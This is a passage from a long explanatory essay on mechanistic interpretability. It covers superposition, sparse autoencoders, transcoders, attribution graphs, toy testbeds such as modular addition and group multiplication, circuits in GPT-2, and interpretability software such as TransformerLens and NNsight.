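Researchers cite the methods and results they use, so following one idea from paper to paper can show whether one project made the next one easier. The best idea to follow is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Olah and his colleagues proposed it in 2020, and by 2025 researchers at several organisations were mapping computations inside large language models with methods designed to undo superposition.

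A shared vocabulary helps separate projects build on each other because researchers are looking for the same things. Researchers who define a feature as a direction in a model's activations also know roughly what counts as finding one. The direction should be active on one recognisable kind of input, and changing it should alter the model's output in a way that fits. Another group can then load the direction, which is a list of numbers for a particular layer of a particular model, and study the circuit around it without repeating the search. These benefits don't depend on whether networks really consist of such directions, so a mistaken vocabulary could organise a field just as well as a correct one.

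### Superposition in a toy model

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They make circuit analysis difficult, because a weight between two such neurons means little. Superposition was a plausible explanation, but nobody had clearly shown it in a neural network until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did so in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They used networks so small and artificial that they knew every feature in advance.

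The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which counts as a feature by definition. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

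L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This is the squared error of the recovery, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers assign to each feature.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network could give the whole dimension to feature 1 (W = [1, 0]) and always output the average value for feature 2, or it could store both features by pointing them in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). With the second option, if only feature 1 is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0. If only feature 2 is active, at 0.8, then h = −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. Both results are correct. The scheme fails only when both features are active at once. If both are at 0.8, they cancel, so h = 0 and the network recovers neither.

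The better option therefore depends on how often the two features are active together. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 when one feature has the dimension to itself and, with zero biases, p²/3 when the two share it in opposite directions. Sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. Its loss is four times that of the dedicated dimension when both features are always active, but about a ninth when each is active one time in ten. Elhage and colleagues compared these options analytically and trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances. In both cases the best arrangement switched abruptly from one option to another.

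The ReLU is essential because without it, the stray −0.8 in the example would count as an error. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

How a network arranges five features of varying importance in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always active, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the others. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stores all five as the corners of a regular pentagon, so each gets two fifths of a dimension. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so an active feature leaks about 0.31 of its value into each neighbour's output, and the network learns slightly negative biases that cut off this noise. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

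Networks can also compute on features stored in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, so the network could handle only 20. When the features were sparse, it handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between features.

They acknowledged that little of the underlying idea was new. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing already studied how to recover sparse signals from a few measurements, and neuroscientists had long discussed codes spread over many neurons. Their contribution was a trained network in which researchers knew the true features and could watch superposition appear and disappear. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats superposition in large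 language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs, because they can have other causes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose incidentally, from noise or the way the network was trained.

### Sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models* also listed ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could train networks without it, though these would probably perform much worse. They could instead search an ordinary trained network's activations for the overlapping directions, or combine the two approaches. Elhage and colleagues described the search as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, though a massive one for a large model.

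Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, carried out such a search. They ran text through small public language models, including Pythia-70M, and collected vectors from the residual stream, which in Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each vector x from a dictionary of directions:

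c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

The f's are the dictionary's features, which are also the rows of the matrix M, and the c's measure how active each one is. A dictionary twice as large as the residual stream would have 1,024 features for Pythia-70M. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, keeps the dictionary faithful to the model. On its own it would constrain the dictionary very little, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same vector in infinitely many ways. The second term penalises total activity, so it favours sums of few directions, and the constant α sets the balance between the terms. The penalty follows from the toy model, where superposition helps only if features are rarely active. Cunningham and colleagues also kept all the f's at the same length. Otherwise, training could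 have shrunk the penalty by making the f's longer and the c's smaller.

They built most of this from existing work, which took much less time than inventing it all would have. The diagnosis came from *Toy Models*, the mathematics from a 1997 paper on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field, and a preliminary version of the method from Lee Sharkey and colleagues. They scored their features with a procedure from Bills and colleagues, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. Their causal test used a sentence-completion task that Wang and colleagues had already analysed, and they ranked the features with an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues.

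Cunningham and colleagues added evidence that the combination works on a language model. One feature was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. The automatic scores, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, were more modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one dictionary. The advantage over simpler methods almost disappeared in the last layer.

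Yun and colleagues had already applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream in 2021, before *Toy Models* appeared. Most interpretability researchers wanted the technique only after *Toy Models* gave them a reason to use it. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also describes the study of superposition as leading to SAEs, and takes that sequence as a model for its own research programme.

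Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same remedy within weeks, for a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A shared diagnosis had led both groups to the same method. They probably duplicated some effort, but each paper also served as a check on the other because they used different models.

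### Transcoders

A dictionary describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the next layer computes with them. MLP layers were the obstacle, as they had been in 2021. An SAE feature typically mixes many neurons, so tracing its effect through an MLP layer means following all of them, and the result holds only for one input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do.

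Their solution changes one term of the SAE's objective. A transcoder is a similar network, but it learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layer instead of its own input:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the z's are the activations of its features. Once trained, the transcoder can stand in for the MLP layer. Each feature has an encoder direction e, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream. Feature i in one layer then contributes directly to feature j in a later layer by the amount

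zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ changes with the input, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights. A researcher can therefore read the connection directly from the weights, much as Olah and colleagues did with the car detector. The same method works for input tokens. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, the tokens with the strongest connections were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these tokens, a researcher can identify it as a feature for surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at any sentences that activate it.

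The training method and evaluation tests for transcoders came from work on SAEs, and the notation came from Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformers. Two earlier papers had proposed transcoders without exploring them. Dunefsky and colleagues contributed the formula, a procedure that uses it to find circuits, and a check that the features remained readable. They inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are better, but it suggests that little readability was lost. They then analyzed the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to judge whether one number is greater than another. Hanna and colleagues had already mapped this circuit, so they could compare their results with an earlier account.

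### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues applied the idea to a whole 18-layer language model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several later MLP layers, and substituted it for the model's MLP layers to create what they called a replacement model. For a given prompt, they held the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from the original model, which made every remaining effect of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate.

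An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the candidates for the next token, and its edges show how much each node directly contributes to another. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open-source version, also lists error nodes. These cover whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so a graph that relies heavily on them explains little. Researchers can test a graph by setting a feature to another value and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

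The features and the linear connections came from the earlier methods, while the replacement model and the graph for a whole prompt were new. A companion paper used graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the paper found similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain the attention patterns that the first version held fixed. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind jointly published replications and further extensions of it on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

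Each attribution graph explains one prompt, whereas transcoders had raised the prospect of explaining the model in general. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explained in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that researchers studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights. These are connections between features that have no useful relationship, and they appear when overlapping feature directions are multiplied together. They clutter any account based on weights alone. Superposition had therefore become a problem again, this time in the connections between features, after SAEs had seemed to deal with it in the activations.

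### An addition from 2026

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions without training a dictionary. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. Combining this average with the model's last scoring step gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the residual stream along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Activations made up of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, form what they call the J-space.

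In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the vectors for many concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

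The J-space adds to this vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use superposition to explain it, describing it as a subset of a larger, overlapping set of feature directions. It contains the features that the model can readily put into words, and most of the model's features lie outside it. If the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false, this explanation would fail, but the swap experiments would still stand because the directions come from measured effects on the output. In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that a single token can name.

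### What is a feature?

The vocabulary's central term has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three:

- A feature could be any function of the input. This is too broad, because it would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat".
- It could be any property that people can understand. This excludes properties that a network has discovered and people haven't yet understood, such as an unknown regularity in how proteins fold.
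- It could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The paper admits that this definition is slightly circular and treats it as provisional, to avoid committing to a definition too early. Nobody can directly check whether a proposed feature of a given language model meets the definition, because the sufficiently large network is hypothetical.

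In practice, many papers treat whatever an SAE finds as a feature, so what counts as a feature depends on the SAE. Small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, and larger ones often split a feature into several narrower ones. A general feature can also stop responding to cases that a more specific feature now covers, which researchers call absorption. These are serious problems for the claim that results add up, because two groups that train dictionaries of different sizes on the same model may give the same name to different things.

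The assumption that features are single directions may also fail. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported features that need more than one dimension, and there is no general way to tell where such a feature ends. Elhage and colleagues had defended the assumption by arguing that most of a network's computation is linear, so directions are the natural way for it to store information. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes the definition as acceptable for the toy model but at best a useful approximation in realistic networks.

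SAEs, transcoders and attribution graphs all describe activations as sums of a few directions, so they share any error in that assumption and can't independently confirm it. An SAE will also produce a dictionary from any activations it receives, whether or not the model uses those directions. But using a common method also makes corrections easy to share. For example, the SAE's penalty on activity makes it systematically underestimate activity, a problem known as shrinkage. Several groups proposed repairs in 2024, and because so many people trained SAEs, a good repair was useful to many other groups.

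### The argument over paradigms

Confusion about basic terms is one reason people often call the field pre-paradigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for a field's shared concepts, methods and standards. On his account, a field without a paradigm has no agreed theory or body of facts. Once a paradigm forms, researchers solve puzzles within it until unexplained results pile up and cause a crisis, which may end in a new paradigm.

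Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of minds as networks of simple units). The ideas that networks represent things across many units and that representations can add together both come from those fields. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel were already looking for the stimuli that most excite a neuron, and neuroscientists disabled parts of brains long before anyone disabled parts of a language model.

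Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves of research. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain understandable structure, but polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second began with *Toy Models* and relied on sparse dictionaries. He thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025, after mixed results from SAEs on practical tasks added to existing problems with feature splitting, feature absorption and the definition of a feature.

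As a possible way out, Sharkey suggests splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. This would define a feature as a property of the input that activates one of these parts. Sharkey works on this approach and says the methods aren't yet robust or scalable enough to prove its worth. Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that most of the argument would read just as well with "activations" in place of "parameters", and asked what made the new approach so different.

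Other commenters questioned this account of the field's origins. One, with a background in neuroscience, pointed out that every experimental science adjusts variables to see what happens, so disabling neurons is weak evidence that the field descends from neuroscience. Another objected that Sharkey's history left out research on explainable AI, which had discussed many of the same problems. This commenter found the failure of SAE features unsurprising and asked why it had taken so long for anyone to point it out. Saphra and Wiegreffe made a similar complaint on behalf of NLP.

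Sharkey concedes that the field could count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning, and his account of its history supports the charge that it ignored older work. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, and sparse coding dates from 1996. Olah drew attention to polysemantic neurons in 2018, but interpretability researchers did not apply sparse coding to them until 2022 or 2023. Sharkey doubts that closer familiarity with neuroscience would have saved a huge amount of time. But sparse coding was available throughout those four or five years, so part of what later looked like a gain from the field's growth was knowledge that its first few members could have borrowed.

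## Small models and toy models as cheap places to start

A newcomer who has learned what features and circuits are still needs a network to study. The most capable language models are a poor choice, because most developers keep the weights private and running such a model takes expensive hardware. Much of the field's early work instead used testbeds, which are models and tasks small enough to analyse cheaply. One graphics card is enough, and a run takes minutes or hours, so a researcher with a wrong idea often finds out the same day. In the smallest testbeds, researchers also know the correct answer to every possible input, much as they knew every feature in the toy model of superposition. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compares the field to open-source software development, partly because people can contribute with so few resources.

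### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The best-known toy task is addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to do this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The model takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and must output their sum modulo 113. It has one layer, with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 neurons.

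There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the model on 30% of them, in 40,000 passes, and tested it on the rest. The model has an estimated 227,000 weights. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the whole run would take about 630 trillion arithmetic operations. A graphics card sustaining a trillion operations a second, well below a consumer card's peak speed, would finish in about ten minutes.

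The model soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 training passes. Other researchers had already seen this delayed improvement on similar tasks and named it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained model does. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the model's first matrix stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

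cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn of the circle changes neither value, which takes care of the "modulo 113". The last step gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. But with a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. When k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The model therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

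The researchers found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 frequencies that the first matrix could have used, only six were present to any real extent, and the later parts of the model used five of those. The trigonometric identities were visible too. Along the direction that the model reads as the cosine for k = 14, the neurons' combined activity was mostly

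44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is almost exactly 44 times the first identity. A multiple of cos(w(a + b)) explained 93.2% of the variance along this direction, and the matching figures for the other nine directions were as high or higher.

These patterns could have been by-products of some other computation, so the researchers also edited the model. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the loss (its error on the task) much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest of the output was noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy didn't change. This evidence is unusually complete, and getting it depended on being able to run the model on every possible question.

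Once the researchers knew the circuit, they defined two progress measures to track how it formed. Restricted loss is the model's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training questions when those five are removed, which should stay low as long as the model relies on memorised answers.

| Training passes | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
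|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circuit was therefore largely in place before the test results improved. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero, and the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The test results improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Researchers can use the measures to explain grokking afterwards but not to predict when it will happen, because they must already know which frequencies the finished model will use.

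Although the hardware was cheap, the work still depended on expert guidance. Nanda thanked Anthropic's interpretability team, and Olah in particular, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

### What later papers did with the same task

The researchers released an annotated notebook with their code and saved models, so others could start from a working example. Many did, usually changing one part of the experiment. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) showed that a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, learned the same kind of Fourier algorithm. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended the sum to as many as five numbers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other operations, such as subtraction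 and multiplication. Not all of these have a known algorithm, so the paper introduced two new progress measures based on patterns in the network's Fourier components. One of them measures how far a few frequencies dominate a layer.

The most useful follow-up, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that many networks much like Nanda's used a different method, named the Pizza algorithm, instead of the one Nanda had found, which became known as the Clock. Networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width and the strength of their attention varied, and many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then proposed a single, more abstract algorithm that covers both.

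Each of these projects took its task, and often its mathematical tools, from an earlier paper, and the researchers knew roughly what a solution would look like. However, the later papers mostly improved the understanding of one small problem, modular addition. They are good evidence that earlier results made further work on that problem easier, but weaker evidence that those results made work easier in the rest of the field.

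### Two explanations of the same network

Expecting a particular solution can also mislead researchers. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock algorithm to mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, such as the numbers 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113. Their main example was the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle.

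Chughtai and his co-authors proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes exactly what a and b did together. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

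"A Toy Model of Universality" analyses one network by hand, following Nanda's lines of evidence, then automates the analysis and applies it to seven groups, two architectures and four training runs of each. This is a clear case of earlier work making later work easier.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment for shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number recording whether a shuffle is even or odd. In their account, the network tracks where cards go.

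Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position m, and the second moves the card in position n to position 5. Together they move a card from position 1 to position 5 exactly when m = n. A typical neuron receives one number that depends on m and another that depends on n, and the two cancel when m = n (2 and −2, for instance). Knowing which of the 25 pairs of starting and final positions apply identifies the combined shuffle. All the shuffles that move a card from one given position to another form a set called a coset.

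Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing how the neurons work. Each neuron turns negative totals into zero, so it can output zero when m and n differ as well as when they match. The network needs extra neurons with the opposite signs to tell these cases apart. When the team replaced the zeroing step with the absolute value, which treats positive and negative totals alike, the loss fell from about two millionths to almost nothing. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect that drop. The team also argued that most of the original evidence fits both explanations. For example, the output scores correlate with the traces, but they would also do so if the network were counting shared cosets.

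In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors, and multiplying by the matrices only rearranges the vectors within each set. For five cards, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges the points in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. This connects the matrices in one account to the card positions in the other.

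They also changed the standard of proof. They turned each explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes longer, so a good explanation should give a guarantee close to that accuracy in less time. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the five-card networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

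Lan and colleagues treat the dispute as a warning, because both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review. It is also a good example of how a testbed helps researchers check each other's claims. Stander and colleagues could recreate the setup exactly and train 128 five-card networks to check their claims, and Nanda, a co-author of the paper they were criticising, told them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. But even though the network had only one hidden layer, the correction took about twenty months, from February 2023 to October 2024. Automation hadn't revealed the problem either. If Stander and colleagues are right, Chughtai and colleagues were mostly measuring things that both kinds of circuit would produce, so repeating the measurements on dozens of networks couldn't show which kind was present.

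### Testbeds made from language models

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a language model trained on ordinary text should use, so researchers who wanted to study such models looked for behaviours simple enough to check.

Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, are one example. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified them by testing for this on repeated sequences of random tokens. They asked whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens better because it has read the earlier ones. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th.

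Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the improvement happened. In small models, knocking out the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational, and something else that forms at the same time could be responsible. The study involved more than 50,000 knock-outs of single heads, so not every project of this period could be done with little compute.

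*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later simplified the problem further, using a minimal task and a simplified transformer. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and its experiments show that only three of those dimensions matter for the formation of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form in this setup grows with the square of the length of the text.

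*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a public model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that runs on almost any graphics card. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

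The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's activation with its activation on another sentence, but only along the direct route to one chosen part of the model. Here, the other sentence had three unrelated names. They identified 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
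|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | Signals, at the second "John", where the name appeared before |
| Induction | Produces the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Passes the signal to the end of the sentence and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
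| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

The backup heads were a surprise. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, the preference for the correct name fell by only 5%. Redundancy like this makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete, so they proposed three tests:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform about as well as the whole model. With the other attention heads held at average values, it kept 87% of the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John".
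- Completeness: removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for random selections of heads, but a deliberate search found selections where the results differed by as much as 87% of the original gap.
- Minimality: every head should contribute something. Each accounted for at least 1% of the gap.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test. It also left out the MLP layers, although the model couldn't do the task when the researchers knocked out every MLP layer after the first. But they correctly predicted from the circuit that a sentence that also repeats "Mary" would confuse the model, since it works by spotting the repeated name. Such sentences raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have made this prediction without knowing the circuit.

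The partly explained circuit became a standard test case for new methods, including Cunningham's sparse autoencoders. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the task to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, partly because it could compare its results with existing work on the circuit. It reports 79.7% accuracy, far below the original 99.3%. The prompts or the scoring probably differed, so results on a shared task are not automatically comparable.

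The circuit is also less useful as a blind test now that it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, a language model, describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and cites published work for their exact positions. The answer credits Anthropic, but the researchers were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. If an AI system meant to discover circuits finds this one, it may be recalling the literature.

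### Do the results hold in larger models?

The main objection to this work is that results from toy models may not transfer to the models people use. Chughtai and colleagues argued that if networks trained on similar tasks learn similar circuits, lessons from small models will carry over. If they don't, researchers should put their effort into automated methods that work on large models directly. They thought that all their networks used the same general algorithm, but when they trained the five-card network 50 times, it used different matrices in different runs. The Clock and Pizza results suggest that even the algorithm can differ between similar networks. A circuit found in one network is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how similar networks work.

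Findings about induction heads have held up fairly well in models much larger than toy models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence from knocking out all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On an artificial sequence task, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task. Knocking out the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

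The indirect-object circuit transferred less well to a larger model. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer. But some of those heads didn't attend to either name, so the explanation from the smaller model didn't fully apply.

Methods have transferred to larger models better than particular circuits have. Work on sparse dictionaries began with a toy model and led to attribution graphs for a commercial model, although sparse autoencoders then gave mixed results on practical tasks.

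In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained language models on Python code and designed them to be as easy to read as toy models, with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss. The circuit that determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark uses only nine connections. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about one researcher-day each.

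One of the three led to a prediction that did transfer to dense models. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average gets diluted as the text grows, so the model should make mistakes on long lists. Both the model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes.

However, weight-sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that the researchers doubt they will ever match the most capable systems. The researchers had also not yet found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate between their activations, but they describe those results as preliminary.

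They released their models, and eight months later *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used one of them to test whether a single weight can have its own explanation. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models did, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. The method could in principle work on dense models too, but first someone has to find a way to divide their weights into parts that people can understand.

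## Open libraries, trained components and benchmarks

A researcher who picked a small testbed in 2021 still had to write the software to look inside it. Ordinary machine-learning software returns a network's output and discards most of the intermediate activations. To keep one, the researcher wrote a hook, a short function that runs whenever the network reaches a chosen point and can copy or replace the activation there. Later projects also needed a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), which could take far more resources to produce than the hooks. By 2025 anyone could download both the software and trained SAEs.

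### Software for reading and changing activations

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, whose public repository dates from August 2022, according to the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that engineers usually design machine-learning software for training models, whereas TransformerLens is for examining the internals of trained ones. The library contains its own version of each supported transformer, with hooks already in place. One line of code runs the model and saves its activations.

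TransformerLens's GitHub stars (user bookmarks) rose from 954 in May 2024 to 1,418 that September, according to Snyk's *transformer-lens*, and to 2,593 by April 2026, according to SourcePulse's *TransformerLens*. depscope's *transformer-lens* lists 19,350 weekly downloads in May 2026, but mirrors and scripts can inflate such counts and caches can lower them, according to *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Projects built on the library, such as *MechIR* (2025), which extends it to the models behind search engines, are better evidence that it saves work.

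NNsight, from a team mostly at Northeastern University, wraps the original model instead of rewriting it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on Llama 3.1 8B. Setting three neurons to a high value at the end of the prompt "The truth is the" makes the model continue with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". This takes six lines of code with ordinary hooks and three with NNsight.

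Researchers save more with a setting that sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and lets many users experiment on the same copy. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory, so few academic groups could run one themselves.

### Models, trained dictionaries and a place to browse them

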